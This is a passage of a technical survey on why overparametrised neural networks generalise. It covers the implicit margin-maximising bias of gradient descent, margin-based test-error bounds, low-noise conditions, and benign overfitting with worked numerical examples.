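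Lyu and Li use the rising margin to derive exact rates for the loss and the weights. The loss falls like 1/(t·(log t)^(2−2/L)), and the length of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/L). With L = 1, these are the rates for linear classifiers. The weights of deep networks grow much more slowly, because small increases in every layer multiply into a large increase in the score. In a ten-layer network, doubling the length of the weights takes a roughly thousandfold increase in log t.

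### What the weights converge to

The smoothed margin rises and has an upper bound, so it converges, but not necessarily to the largest possible value. The max-margin problem for a network is to minimise ½‖w‖² subject to mᵢ(w) ≥ 1 for every training example. Lyu and Li proved that any limit of the direction u, suitably rescaled, is a KKT point of this problem. It satisfies

w = Σ αᵢ∇mᵢ(w),

where no coefficient αᵢ is negative and αᵢ is zero unless mᵢ = 1.

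To see why, we measure time by log g instead of t. The inequality from step 4 implies that log γ̃ grows at a rate of at least L times the squared turning speed. Since log γ̃ can rise by only a finite amount while log g grows forever, the weights must hardly turn at some moments. At those moments, the velocity Σ e^(−mᵢ)∇mᵢ points almost exactly along w, which is the condition above with αᵢ proportional to e^(−mᵢ). As in the linear case, examples with larger scores drop out because their share of the velocity vanishes.

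For networks that are smooth in their weights, Lyu and Li restate the condition in a form that recovers part of the 2018 argument. They replace each input with the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, computed at the limit. The limiting weights are then the hard-margin support vector machine for these new inputs. So a linear approximation of the network has a maximum margin, but the approximation depends on where training ended. The condition does not show whether the network would have a larger margin at a different endpoint.

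A linear problem has only one KKT point, the optimum, so the starting weights do not matter in the limit. A deep network can have many KKT points with different margins, and the starting weights can determine which one training reaches. The first step of the margin argument therefore only partly holds for deep networks. Vardi compares convergence to a KKT point with convergence to a point of zero gradient, which need not be a minimum.

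Lyu and Li also left open whether the direction of the weights converges. They constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction does converge in homogeneous networks with standard layers. They require the network to be "definable", a technical condition that rules out endless oscillation and that ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers all satisfy. The direction then traces a path of finite length, because the length remaining is bounded by a function of the gap between the smoothed margin and its limit. The normalised score of every training example therefore converges too.

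Ji and Telgarsky saw the same behaviour on CIFAR-10. They plotted the normalised scores of all training images for a homogeneous version of AlexNet and for DenseNet, whose biases and skip connections put it outside the theorem. The curves flattened out for both networks.

### A limit with less than half the maximum margin

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) examines when the KKT point is an actual optimum. Its simplest ReLU example where the KKT point is not an optimum has two hidden neurons and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1. The network's output is v₁ReLU(w₁·x) + v₂ReLU(w₂·x).

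Suppose at the start the first neuron is active (has a positive input) on both examples, its output weight v₁ is positive, and the second neuron is active on neither. The second neuron then gets no gradient, so it never changes. The first behaves like a linear classifier, and its input weights turn towards (0, 1), midway between the two inputs. After rescaling, the limit is w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2, and the second neuron's weights are zero. Both examples have a score of 2 · 2 · ¼ = 1, and the squared length of the weights is 8.

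A nearby network achieves the same margin with a smaller squared length. Tilting the first neuron slightly to w₁ = (0.025, 1.9) keeps the first example's score at 1 but lowers the second's to 0.9. Pointing the second neuron at the second input, with just enough weight, adds the missing 0.1. The squared length is then about 7.80. Arbitrarily small versions of this change also reduce the squared length, so the limit of gradient flow is not even a local optimum.

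The best solution assigns one neuron to each input and has a squared length of about 3.88. Gradient flow therefore ends with a normalised margin of 1/8 (0.125), although 1/3.88 (about 0.258) is possible. If the inputs are (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01) instead, the best margin is about 50 times the one that gradient flow reaches. This ratio grows without bound as the inputs get closer to pointing in opposite directions.

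Vardi and colleagues note that standard random starting weights lead to this outcome with positive probability and that small changes to the inputs do not prevent it. The probability is low in this example, though, with about 0.6% of starts meeting the conditions if the two neurons have random directions and random output signs. Most of the paper's other negative examples depend on a specially chosen start, and Vardi and colleagues do not estimate how likely such starts are.

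### When the limit is an optimum

The same paper also has positive results for linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear function between them, and for some ReLU networks. The table lists what Vardi and colleagues proved about the limit of gradient flow once the network has separated its training data. "Active inputs" means that at the limit, every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example. In a diagonal network, each hidden neuron has a single incoming connection.

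| Network | Condition at the limit | What the limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | None | Global optimum |
| Two-layer linear, no shared weights | No hidden neuron has zero weights | Global optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights | Active inputs | Local optimum, not always global |
| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | Active inputs | Sometimes not even a local optimum |
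| Diagonal with three or more layers, linear or ReLU | Active inputs | Sometimes not even a local optimum |

A weaker property holds for all the linear networks in the paper, including convolutional ones. Each layer maximizes the margin given the other layers, so increasing the margin requires changing at least two layers at once. For ReLU networks with active inputs, each layer is at least a local optimum in this sense.

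Even a global optimum can mean different things in different architectures, because the theorems are stated in terms of the length of the weights, not the size of the function the weights compute. In a two-layer diagonal linear network, the effective weight on input i is aᵢbᵢ. The smallest value of aᵢ² + bᵢ² that gives aᵢbᵢ = βᵢ is 2|βᵢ|, so minimising the length of the weights minimises the sum of the absolute values |βᵢ| instead of the sum of their squares.

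With a single positive training example at (1, 2), a linear classifier converges to the direction (1, 2), while the best diagonal network has β = (0, ½) and ignores the first input. If the diagonal network starts with zero weights on the second input, gradient flow never changes them and ends with β = (1, 0), which still labels the example correctly, as do the other two classifiers. This is another of the paper's examples of a limit that is not a local optimum.

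### Very wide two-layer networks

In the two-neuron example, training fails because no neuron starts out active on just one of the inputs. A network with enough neurons pointing in all directions would have some that do. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) studied networks with infinitely many neurons and described them by how much weight lies in each possible neuron direction. The score is linear in these amounts, so the margin problem is convex even though the training process is not.

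They proved that gradient flow reaches the global maximum of a margin under three conditions:

- The starting weights cover every neuron direction.
- The distribution of weight over directions converges during training, and so do the relative pulls of the training examples.
- The neurons are smooth, for example because they use the square of the ReLU.

The first condition holds for common random starts, such as Gaussian weights. If all neurons start identical, they stay identical, and the limit is usually not optimal. Chizat and Bach assume the second condition but could not prove it. For the plain ReLU, they have only a partial result, which relies on an assumption they describe as arguably too strong. The theorem also gives no bound on how wide the network must be or how long training takes.

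This margin uses the variation norm, which is the smallest total weight needed to build a function out of neurons of length 1. Maximizing this margin tends to produce functions made of few neurons, with decision boundaries composed of straight pieces. Training only the output layer, with the hidden neurons fixed at their random starting values, converges to a max-margin classifier for a different norm, with smooth boundaries. In one simulation, Chizat and Bach started a ReLU network with very large weights and trained both layers. The network first approached the max-margin classifier of its linear approximation at the starting weights, and only later the one for the variation norm.

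Which margin a network has nearly maximised can therefore depend on when training stops. Vardi describes a similar result for diagonal linear networks. If training ends at a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰, and the starting weights are large compared with this loss, the network behaves as if it minimised the ordinary Euclidean norm, as a plain linear classifier does. The preference for sparse weights appears only later in training.

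For networks of finite width, Ji and Telgarsky proved an approximate version of the global result for squared-ReLU neurons. If at some time every neuron is within ε of its final direction, and every possible direction has a neuron of each output sign within ε of it, then the final margin is at most 4ε below the maximum. The number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the input dimension, so the result is of little use for images.

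### Biases, residual connections and other activations

Most networks in use are not homogeneous. In a two-layer ReLU network with a bias b added after the last layer, doubling all the parameters multiplies the main part of the score by four but b only by two. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also combine terms that scale differently. In 2022 Vardi still described such networks as not well understood.

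Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the theory to many non-homogeneous networks. In a homogeneous network of order M, w·∇f equals M·f by Euler's theorem. They allow the two sides to differ by an error that grows no faster than ‖w‖ to the power M − 1, and call such networks near-homogeneous. This covers biases, residual connections, and activation functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, as well as the standard image networks ResNet and DenseNet without batch normalisation.

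The assumption about separation has to be stronger. The network must classify every training example correctly, and the loss must also be so small that the scores exceed a bound on the lower-order terms. Cai and colleagues prove that if training reaches such a point, gradient flow behaves much as before. The length of the weights grows without limit, a modified version of the normalised margin rises steadily, and the direction converges.

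Suitable weights provably exist whenever the leading part of the network can separate the data. It is harder to prove that training finds them. The proof covers a small two-layer network with residual connections, trained from zero initialization on data that are linearly separable and symmetric about the origin.

Under a further smoothness condition, the limit is a KKT point of a different margin problem, whose constraints involve only the highest-order part of the network. This part excludes the residual connections and the biases after the first layer, but they still matter at any realistic training time. In a 50-layer ResNet, the weights grow like (log t)^(1/50), so the influence of the lower-order terms hardly shrinks even in long training runs.

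The smoothness condition is also restrictive because it requires the leading part to have continuous derivatives. This excludes the plain ReLU and also GELU, which approaches a ReLU as the weights grow. For these networks, the theorem shows that the modified margin rises and the direction converges, but not that the limit is a KKT point.

Work in 2026 has mostly varied the algorithm. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) derives KKT conditions for the limit of mirror flow, a generalisation of gradient flow. These conditions belong to a margin problem that measures the size of the weights differently. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) similarly shows that the optimisers it studies lead to margins in other norms. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) studies gradient descent with large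 steps on three training points that no linear classifier can separate. An earlier theorem on large steps doesn't cover this case because it requires smooth activations.

### Features of practical networks that the proofs do not cover

The largest gap is that the definition of near-homogeneity excludes normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, and softmax attention, which computes weighted averages of its inputs. The outputs of these components stay bounded however large the network's weights become, so they do not fit the definition. Cai and colleagues expect that a more general definition could include them, but leave this for future work. Most modern image networks use normalisation, and transformers, the standard architecture for language models, use both.

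The general theorems for ReLU networks also assume infinitely small training steps, because the proofs for ordinary gradient descent need second derivatives that the ReLU lacks. Ji and Telgarsky list stochastic gradient descent and rates of convergence among the open problems. Weight decay keeps the weights from growing without limit, so networks trained with it need a separate analysis. The theorems do not apply to a network that never classifies all its training examples correctly, either because it is too small or because training ends early.

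## Theorems that link margin and low noise to test error

The proofs about gradient descent assume nothing about where the training data come from, so they imply nothing about new examples. Statistical theorems do apply to new examples, provided that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Some bound the test error in terms of the margin on the training data. Others assume that few inputs have label probabilities near one half, and show that the classification error can then fall much faster than the loss. These theorems cover different kinds of classifier, and none gives a useful guarantee for a deep network that has fitted wrong labels.

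### A margin bound for linear classifiers

Consider linear classifiers with weights of length 1, so that the signed score of a correctly classified example is its distance from the boundary. Let R be an upper limit on the length of the inputs, and choose a margin level γ before seeing the data. With high probability, every such classifier satisfies

test error ≤ (share of training examples with a signed score below γ) + 2R/(γ√n) + a confidence term.

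The confidence term shrinks like 1/√n and is about 0.02 for 50,000 examples at 99% confidence. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, which holds even when there are infinitely many.

It follows from a general lemma, which is the starting point of *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017). For linear classifiers, the argument has three steps.

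1. Replace the classification error with a ramp, which counts an example as 1 if its signed score is zero or less, as 0 if the score is at least γ, and as something in between otherwise. On the test data the average ramp value is at least the error. On the training data it is at most the share of examples with scores below γ.
2. Measure how well linear classifiers can fit pure noise. Give each training input a random sign and look for the weights whose scores agree best with the signs. The best weights point along the signed sum of the inputs, and the average agreement is the length of that sum divided by n. The sum is a random walk of n steps, each no longer than R, so its length is typically at most R√n, whatever the number of dimensions. The average agreement, known as the Rademacher complexity, is therefore at most R/√n.
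3. Pass the scores through the ramp. Its slope is 1/γ, which raises the complexity to at most R/(γ√n). The lemma bounds the gap between the two averages by twice this amount plus the confidence term.

With R = 1, n = 50,000 and γ = 0.1, the middle term is 2/(0.1 × 223.6), or about 9%. With γ = 0.01 it is about 89%, which is higher than the 50% error of random guessing between two classes. Lowering the term to 1% at γ = 0.1 would take four million examples.

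If a classifier interpolates the training data with a normalised margin of γ, the share of training examples with a margin below γ is zero. The max-margin classifier therefore has the lowest middle term of any interpolating classifier. This is the simplest form of the margin argument's second step.

### How wrong labels enter the bound

Suppose two training inputs lie 0.02 apart and have opposite labels, perhaps because one label is wrong. A classifier that gets both right with margin at least γ must give them scores that differ by at least 2γ. When the weights have length 1, the two scores can differ by at most the distance between the inputs, which is 0.02. So γ is at most 0.01, and the bound for an interpolating classifier rises to at least 89%.

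The bound can still be useful with one such pair, because it allows some training examples to have margins below γ. If the other 49,998 examples all have margins of at least 0.1, we can set γ to 0.1 and count the pair as failures, which adds 0.004 percentage points to the 9%. However, gradient descent increases the smallest margin, and the classifier that maximizes it may give many other examples smaller margins than another classifier would.

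The problem is more serious when many labels are wrong. If one label in ten is flipped at random, the Bayes error is 10%, so no valid bound on the test error can be lower. For R = 1 and 50,000 examples, a linear classifier that interpolates the data therefore has, with high probability, a normalised margin of at most about 0.11, because a larger margin would bring the bound below 10%. With five million examples the limit is about 0.009. The margin has to shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, so extra data does not reduce the term 2R/(γ√n).

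### Margin bounds for deep networks

Margin bounds were well established before deep learning revived interest in them. The first rigorous ones for linear classifiers date from 1998. Researchers used similar bounds to explain why, in boosting, the gap between training and test error does not grow in step with the number of simple classifiers added to the weighted vote. Bartlett and colleagues adapted the idea to deep networks that choose among several classes, where an example's margin is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score.

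For a ReLU network with L layers, let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Let bᵢ be the sum of the lengths of the layer's incoming weight vectors, one for each neuron, measured from reference values chosen before training, such as zero. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the term 2R/(γ√n) becomes R·S/(γ√n), where

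S = s₁s₂···s_L · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The product of the spectral norms limits how much the output can change when the input changes. It enters the proof because Bartlett and colleagues approximate each layer by a matrix from a finite list, and later layers can magnify the approximation errors by at most the product of their spectral norms. The width of the network appears explicitly only in a logarithm, although bᵢ tends to grow with the width.

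As with linear classifiers, the margin has to be normalised. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), points out that a bound based on raw margins would be invalid, because rescaling the weights could make the bound arbitrarily small.

The theorems about gradient flow normalise the margin by ‖w‖^L rather than by S. The product of the spectral norms in S is at most ‖w‖^L divided by L^(L/2), so a margin that is large relative to ‖w‖^L is also large relative to that product. This does not directly control the second factor in S, so the normalised margin that gradient flow increases is not quite the quantity in the bound.

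For networks of realistic size, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing about test error. This happens even in a favourable artificial case. Suppose a network has 1,024 inputs, four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs. Suppose also that the incoming weight vectors in each layer have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so that every spectral norm is 1, and that the reference values are zero. Then S is about 8,300. No example can have a margin above √2·R, so with 50,000 examples the main term is at least 26, or 2,600%. Bringing it below 100% would take about 35 million examples, even without the constants and logarithms.

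Depth makes this worse because the product of spectral norms allows for an input that every layer stretches as much as it can. Layers usually stretch real inputs by less than that, and the gap can multiply from layer to layer. No proof can remove the product entirely without using other information about the network, because Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity of all ReLU networks with a product of at most r grows at least in proportion to r.

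They used the bound to choose a normalisation for measured margins, which then distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. They did not use it to certify any network, and they noted that there was still no proof that stochastic gradient descent finds networks with large margins. The later theorems about homogeneous networks fill part of that gap.

### The objection of Nagarajan and Kolter

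A bound that is too large can still be informative if it rises and falls with the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that bounds for deep networks can move in the opposite direction to the test error. They trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on training sets of different sizes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each run used one example per step and continued until 99% of the training examples had an unnormalised margin of at least 10.

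| Quantity | Growth with the number of examples n | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | Divided by 2.7 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | At least n^0.4 | Multiplied by 2.5 or more |
| Product of spectral norms | About n | Multiplied by 10 |
| Margin bounds | At least n^0.68 | Multiplied by 4.8 or more |

The bounds contain a factor of 1/√n, but the weight norms in the numerator grow faster than √n, so the bounds grow with more data. A classical bound based on the number of parameters is also far too large, but it shrinks with more data. The margin bounds behaved better with larger batches.

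Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all these bounds. A uniform-convergence bound limits the gap between training and test error for every classifier in a set at once. One can tighten it by removing classifiers that the algorithm never produces. They constructed an example in which the bound is useless even for the smallest possible set, which contains only the classifiers that the algorithm produces on typical training sets.

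Each input in the example has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2y·u, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D random coordinates, with D much larger than n, and a squared length of about 32. The algorithm starts at zero and takes one gradient step that raises the signed scores. After this step, the signal weights are 2n·u, and the noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

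- A new example has a signed score of about 4, all of it from the signal. Its noise is nearly perpendicular to the training noise and adds only a random error with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000 this is about 1, so the classifier gets fewer than one new example in 20,000 wrong.
- A training example has a score of about 36, because its own noise vector is part of the weights and adds 32.
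- A training example with its noise reversed has a score of about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets it wrong.

Reversing the noise in the whole training set therefore produces a set on which the classifier is always wrong. This reversed set is as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform-convergence bound has to hold for nearly all training sets combined with all the classifiers trained on them, so it has to cover the original classifier paired with the reversed set. The bound is therefore at least nearly 100%, although the classifier's true error is almost zero.

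The linear margin bound also fails here. The weights have length about 6√n, so the normalised margin is 36/(6√n) = 6/√n. The inputs have length about 5.7, so the middle term is 2 × 5.7/6 ≈ 1.9 for every n.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of training examples, n, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly like 1/√n. But when they moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points, and that these distortions rarely affect new inputs.

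The objection has limits. A classifier has much higher error on the reversed set than on the source as a whole, whereas overfitting means low error on the training sample and high error on the source. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument would not apply to a bound that ruled out only overfitting. They reply that existing techniques bound the gap between the two errors in both directions at once, and that making them one-sided is difficult. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

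The result also does not contradict the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence may still not account for why a particular algorithm does well on a particular data source. The objection therefore weakens one kind of proof that a large margin gives a low test error, but it is not evidence that margins are irrelevant.

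### The low-noise and hard-margin conditions

Another group of theorems makes assumptions about the source of the data instead of measuring the training set. They use the average label at an input x,

E[Y|x] = P(y = +1 | x) − P(y = −1 | x),

which runs from −1 to 1. If nine out of ten examples with input x belong to class +1, then E[Y|x] = 0.8. The best possible classifier picks the sign of E[Y|x], and inputs with values near zero are the hardest, because their labels are close to coin flips.

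The low-noise condition, which Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced in 1999, limits how common such inputs are. It holds with exponent α if, for some constant C and every t > 0,

P(|E[Y|X]| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α.

A larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If E[Y|x] = x, the probability that |E[Y|x]| is at most t is t, so α is 1. If E[Y|x] has the same sign as x and magnitude √|x|, it moves away from zero faster, so the probability is t² and α is 2.

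The strongest form is the hard-margin condition, which requires |E[Y|x]| ≥ δ for some fixed δ > 0 and almost all inputs x. This condition constrains the label probabilities of the data source. It differs from the margin of a hard-margin support vector machine, which is a distance that depends on the training set and the classifier.

These conditions change how fast a classifier can learn. *Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy of classification* (Pentacaput, 2018) reviews the rates that hold for the worst source in a given family. Without a condition on label probabilities, the excess error cannot fall faster than 1/√n, however smooth E[Y|x] is. With the low-noise condition, it falls like n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+r)), where r is larger for richer families. The rate approaches 1/n as α grows.

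### Why the error can reach its floor before the loss does

The hard-margin condition matters because optimal classification depends only on the sign of E[Y|x]. Under the square loss, the best possible score at x is E[Y|x]. If |E[Y|x]| is at least δ and an estimate is off by less than δ at every input, the estimate always has the right sign. Its classification error then equals the Bayes error, so further training can reduce the square loss but not the classification error.

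For example, suppose |E[Y|x]| is 0.8 at every input, so the Bayes error is 10%, and the estimate is off by a constant amount.

| Error of the estimate at each input | Square loss above its minimum | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% |

In the earlier example of growing weights, the loss rose while the decisions stayed the same. Here it falls while they stay the same.

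The argument also gives a weaker result under the low-noise condition. An estimate that is off by at most ε can have the wrong sign only where |E[Y|x]| ≤ ε. Choosing the wrong class at such an input raises the error there by |E[Y|x]|, which is at most ε. The excess error is therefore at most ε times the probability of such inputs, which is at most C·ε^(1+α). Pentacaput uses a bound of this form. In the two examples, an estimate off by at most 0.1 has an excess error of at most 1% when α = 1 and at most 0.1% when α = 2. Under the hard-margin condition with δ above 0.1, the same estimate has zero excess error.

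### Exponential rates and the estimators they cover

To get a convergence rate from the sign argument, we need to show that the estimate is very likely to come close enough. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach proved this for kernel methods in *Exponential Convergence of Testing Error for Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2017). Kernel methods are linear classifiers that use a large, often infinite, set of features computed from the input. Training makes a single pass through the data with the square loss and a fixed penalty λ on the size of the function.

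The penalty pulls the solution away from E[Y|x], even with unlimited data. But if λ is small enough, the penalised solution still has the right sign everywhere and an absolute value of at least δ/2. Any estimate within δ/2 of the penalised solution therefore makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier. The probability that the estimate is further away than this falls exponentially with n.

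With a constant step size and averaging over the second half of the steps, the expected excess error is at most 4·exp(−δ²K(n + 1)) once the number of examples n is large enough, where K depends on the kernel and the penalty. If the exponential factor is 1%, doubling the number of examples reduces it to about 0.01%, whereas an excess loss that falls like 1/n would only halve. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues argue that image classification fits the hard-margin condition well, because people rarely confuse a car with a pedestrian.

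Two later papers extend the result. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Exponential Convergence Rates of Expected Classification Errors* (Nitanda and Suzuki, 2018) proves exponential rates for the logistic loss and several others, again with a penalty. *Exponential Convergence Rates of Classification Errors on Learning with SGD* (Yashima, Nitanda and Suzuki, 2019) replaces the kernel with a finite number of random features, which resembles a two-layer network with a fixed hidden layer. Once there are enough features, the rate does not depend on their number. Extra parameters therefore do not harm the classification error here, although the penalty helps to control them.

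Normally, weakening the penalty λ lowers the bias (the error that remains with unlimited data) and raises the variance (the error due to the particular sample). The best λ balances the two and changes with the sample size n. In *Multiclass learning with margin*, Vigogna, Meanti and colleagues (2022) show that for problems with several classes, under the hard-margin condition, the bias in the classification error is zero for every λ below some threshold λ*, so λ can stay fixed as n grows. They describe this as "no bias-variance trade-off" and suggest that it may help explain why highly overparametrised models do not overfit.

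The result still requires a penalty. For the square loss, the bound on the excess error is proportional to exp(−nδ²λ/b²), where b measures how much the estimate varies between samples. Halving λ doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee, and the guarantee disappears as λ goes to zero, which is the limit that matters for interpolation. The proof also assumes that the penalised solution approaches the unpenalised one uniformly over all inputs and that estimates from samples concentrate around the penalised solution. Vigogna and colleagues give kernel methods as a setting where these assumptions can hold and leave deep networks to future work.

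Their experiments illustrate the sign argument. They generated two-dimensional data with three separate classes and trained a random-feature model by gradient descent on penalised losses, repeating each run on 20 new datasets. The test error reached zero many epochs before the test loss stopped falling. In another experiment, without a hard margin, they varied α. The theory predicts that the error falls like n^(−α/2), so each unit of α should add 0.5 to the decay exponent. The measured increase was 0.35 per unit.

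The corresponding theorem for ordinary deep networks came only in 2025. Earlier exponential rates applied to networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model. Under the hard-margin condition, *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers* (Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) proves an excess error of order n^(−a), where a can be arbitrarily large if E[Y|x] is smooth enough. The rate is exponential in the special case where the label probabilities come from another network that the trained network can reproduce exactly.

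The theorem is about the network that minimises the square loss plus a penalty on the weights. Finding this network is a hard optimisation problem, and the paper does not prove that gradient descent solves it.

| Theorem | Classifier | Fitting method | Excess error under the hard-margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues | Kernel method, two classes | One pass of stochastic gradient descent, square loss, penalty | Exponentially small in n |
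| Nitanda and Suzuki | Kernel method, two classes | Stochastic gradient descent, logistic and similar losses, penalty | Exponentially small in the number of steps, each with a new example |
| Yashima and colleagues | Linear in random features, two classes | Stochastic gradient descent, penalty | Exponentially small, at a rate that does not depend on the number of features |
| Vigogna and colleagues | Mainly kernel methods, several classes | Any method whose estimates concentrate around the penalised solution | Exponentially small in n |
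| Tepakbong and colleagues | Deep network, two classes | Exact minimiser of the square loss plus a penalty | Order n^(−a) with large a, exponential in a special case |

None of these theorems covers gradient descent that runs without a penalty until it fits every training label. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues report that the error also fell fast without the penalty, but they had no proof, and their method passes through the data only once, which is far from training to interpolation.

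### Two meanings of low noise

In these theorems, "low noise" means that label probabilities stay away from one half. The phrase can also mean that few training labels are wrong, which an interpolating classifier needs to keep a large margin. A dataset can have either property without the other.

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues give the example of two classes separated by a gap, with each label flipped with probability p. Then |E[Y|x]| = 1 − 2p everywhere, so the hard-margin condition holds for any p below one half. The table shows the consequences for a training set of 50,000 examples.

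| Source of the data | Smallest value of \|E[Y\|x]\| | Hard-margin condition | Expected number of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut classes, no flips | 1 | Holds | 0 |
| Clear-cut classes, 10% flipped | 0.8 | Holds | 5,000 |
| Clear-cut classes, 40% flipped | 0.2 | Holds | 20,000 |
| 98% of inputs clear-cut, E[Y\|x] spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 for the rest | 0 | Fails | About 475 |

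With 10% of its labels flipped, the source easily satisfies the strongest low-noise condition in the literature, even though an interpolating network has to fit 5,000 wrong labels. The last source fails this condition, although fewer than 1% of its labels are wrong.

This weakens the third step of the margin argument, for which Poggio and colleagues cite Tsybakov's conditions. The fast rates under those conditions apply to penalised estimators, which, unlike the max-margin classifier, do not have to fit wrong labels.

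The sign argument fails at training inputs with wrong labels. Suppose that E[Y|x] = 0.8 at an input whose label was flipped to −1. A network that matches this label under the square loss has a score of −1 there, so it is off by 1.8, while the argument requires an error below 0.8. A mistake at that exact input hardly affects the test error, because new examples almost never coincide with old ones. The effect on test error depends on how far the wrong predictions extend around each mislabeled input, which mathematicians have calculated exactly only in simplified models.

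## Solvable models in which fitting wrong labels does little harm

Fitting wrong labels harms some methods much more than others, even when they fit the training data equally well. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sort methods by the test error they approach as the number of noisy training examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the Bayes error, catastrophic if it approaches chance level, and tempered if it settles in between.

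The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example, is the standard example of tempered overfitting. Suppose the true classes are clear-cut and one label in ten is wrong, in both the training and test data. With enough data, the nearest neighbour almost always belongs to the right class, but its label is wrong 10% of the time. The rule disagrees with the test label when exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. The excess error is therefore 8 percentage points, and more data does not reduce it.

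In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) compared five methods on 4,096 examples in which only one of 17 features mattered and 15% of the labels were wrong on average. All five fitted 99.9% of the training labels. Excess error was 13.1 percentage points for a full-depth decision tree, 12.5 for the one-nearest-neighbour rule, 6.4 for gradient boosting, 0.5 for a random forest and 0.1 for a purpose-built fifth method. This last method returns the stored label for any input in the training set, and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the relevant feature.

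Gradient descent does not build a look-up table, but in very many dimensions a linear classifier can act much like one.

### An example with 100 points in 10,000 dimensions

Let two classes have centres μ and −μ with ‖μ‖² = 40. Each input is its class centre plus a noise vector z, whose 10,000 coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The training set has 100 examples, of which ten carry the wrong label. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, use this kind of data to explain their proof, together with the classifier

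w = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

This is the direction of the first gradient step from zero on the logistic loss, because at zero weights every example in the gradient is scaled by the same factor, 0.5.

The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. Each has a length of about 100, so its dot product with itself is about 10,000. Its dot product with another noise vector typically has a magnitude of about 100 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A training example therefore has a large effect on its own score and a small effect on the score of any other input.

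The 90 correctly labelled examples each add μ to w, in the direction of the true rule, and the 10 mislabelled examples each subtract it, leaving 80μ. For a new input, this contributes 80 × 40 = 3,200 to the score in favour of the true class. The 100 training noise vectors contribute about 100 each with random signs, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 1,000. The new input's own noise along μ raises the standard deviation to about 1,100. The signal is 2.9 times this, so the classifier misclassifies about 0.2% of new inputs relative to their true classes.

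When a training input has the wrong label, its own term adds about 10,000 to its signed score. The other 99 examples pull towards its true class and subtract about 3,200, leaving about 6,800. That is roughly six times the spread, so the classifier fits the wrong label.

Each wrong label does raise the error, because it lowers the signal by 80. With no wrong labels, the error would be 0.04% instead of 0.2%. With 25 it would be 2.8%, and with 40 it would be 21%, although the classifier fits every label in all these cases.

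The number of dimensions matters in two ways. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed.

| Dimensions | Typical signed score of a wrongly labelled training example | Signal on a new input, relative to the spread | Error relative to true classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2,200 (not fitted) | 5.4 | Almost 0% |
| 10,000 | 6,800 (fitted) | 2.9 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 96,800 (fitted) | 1.0 | 16% |
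| 1,000,000 | 996,800 (fitted) | 0.3 | 37% |

With 1,000 dimensions, this classifier doesn't fit the wrong labels, because the correctly labeled examples outweigh them. With a million dimensions, it fits them easily, but the accumulated noise is much larger than the signal. If a share η of the labels is wrong and p is the number of dimensions, the squared ratio of the signal to the noise from the training examples is (1 − 2η)²n‖μ‖⁴/p. Low error therefore requires n‖μ‖⁴ to be much larger than p, a condition that also appears in the theorems about networks.

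### When the minimum-norm and max-margin solutions coincide

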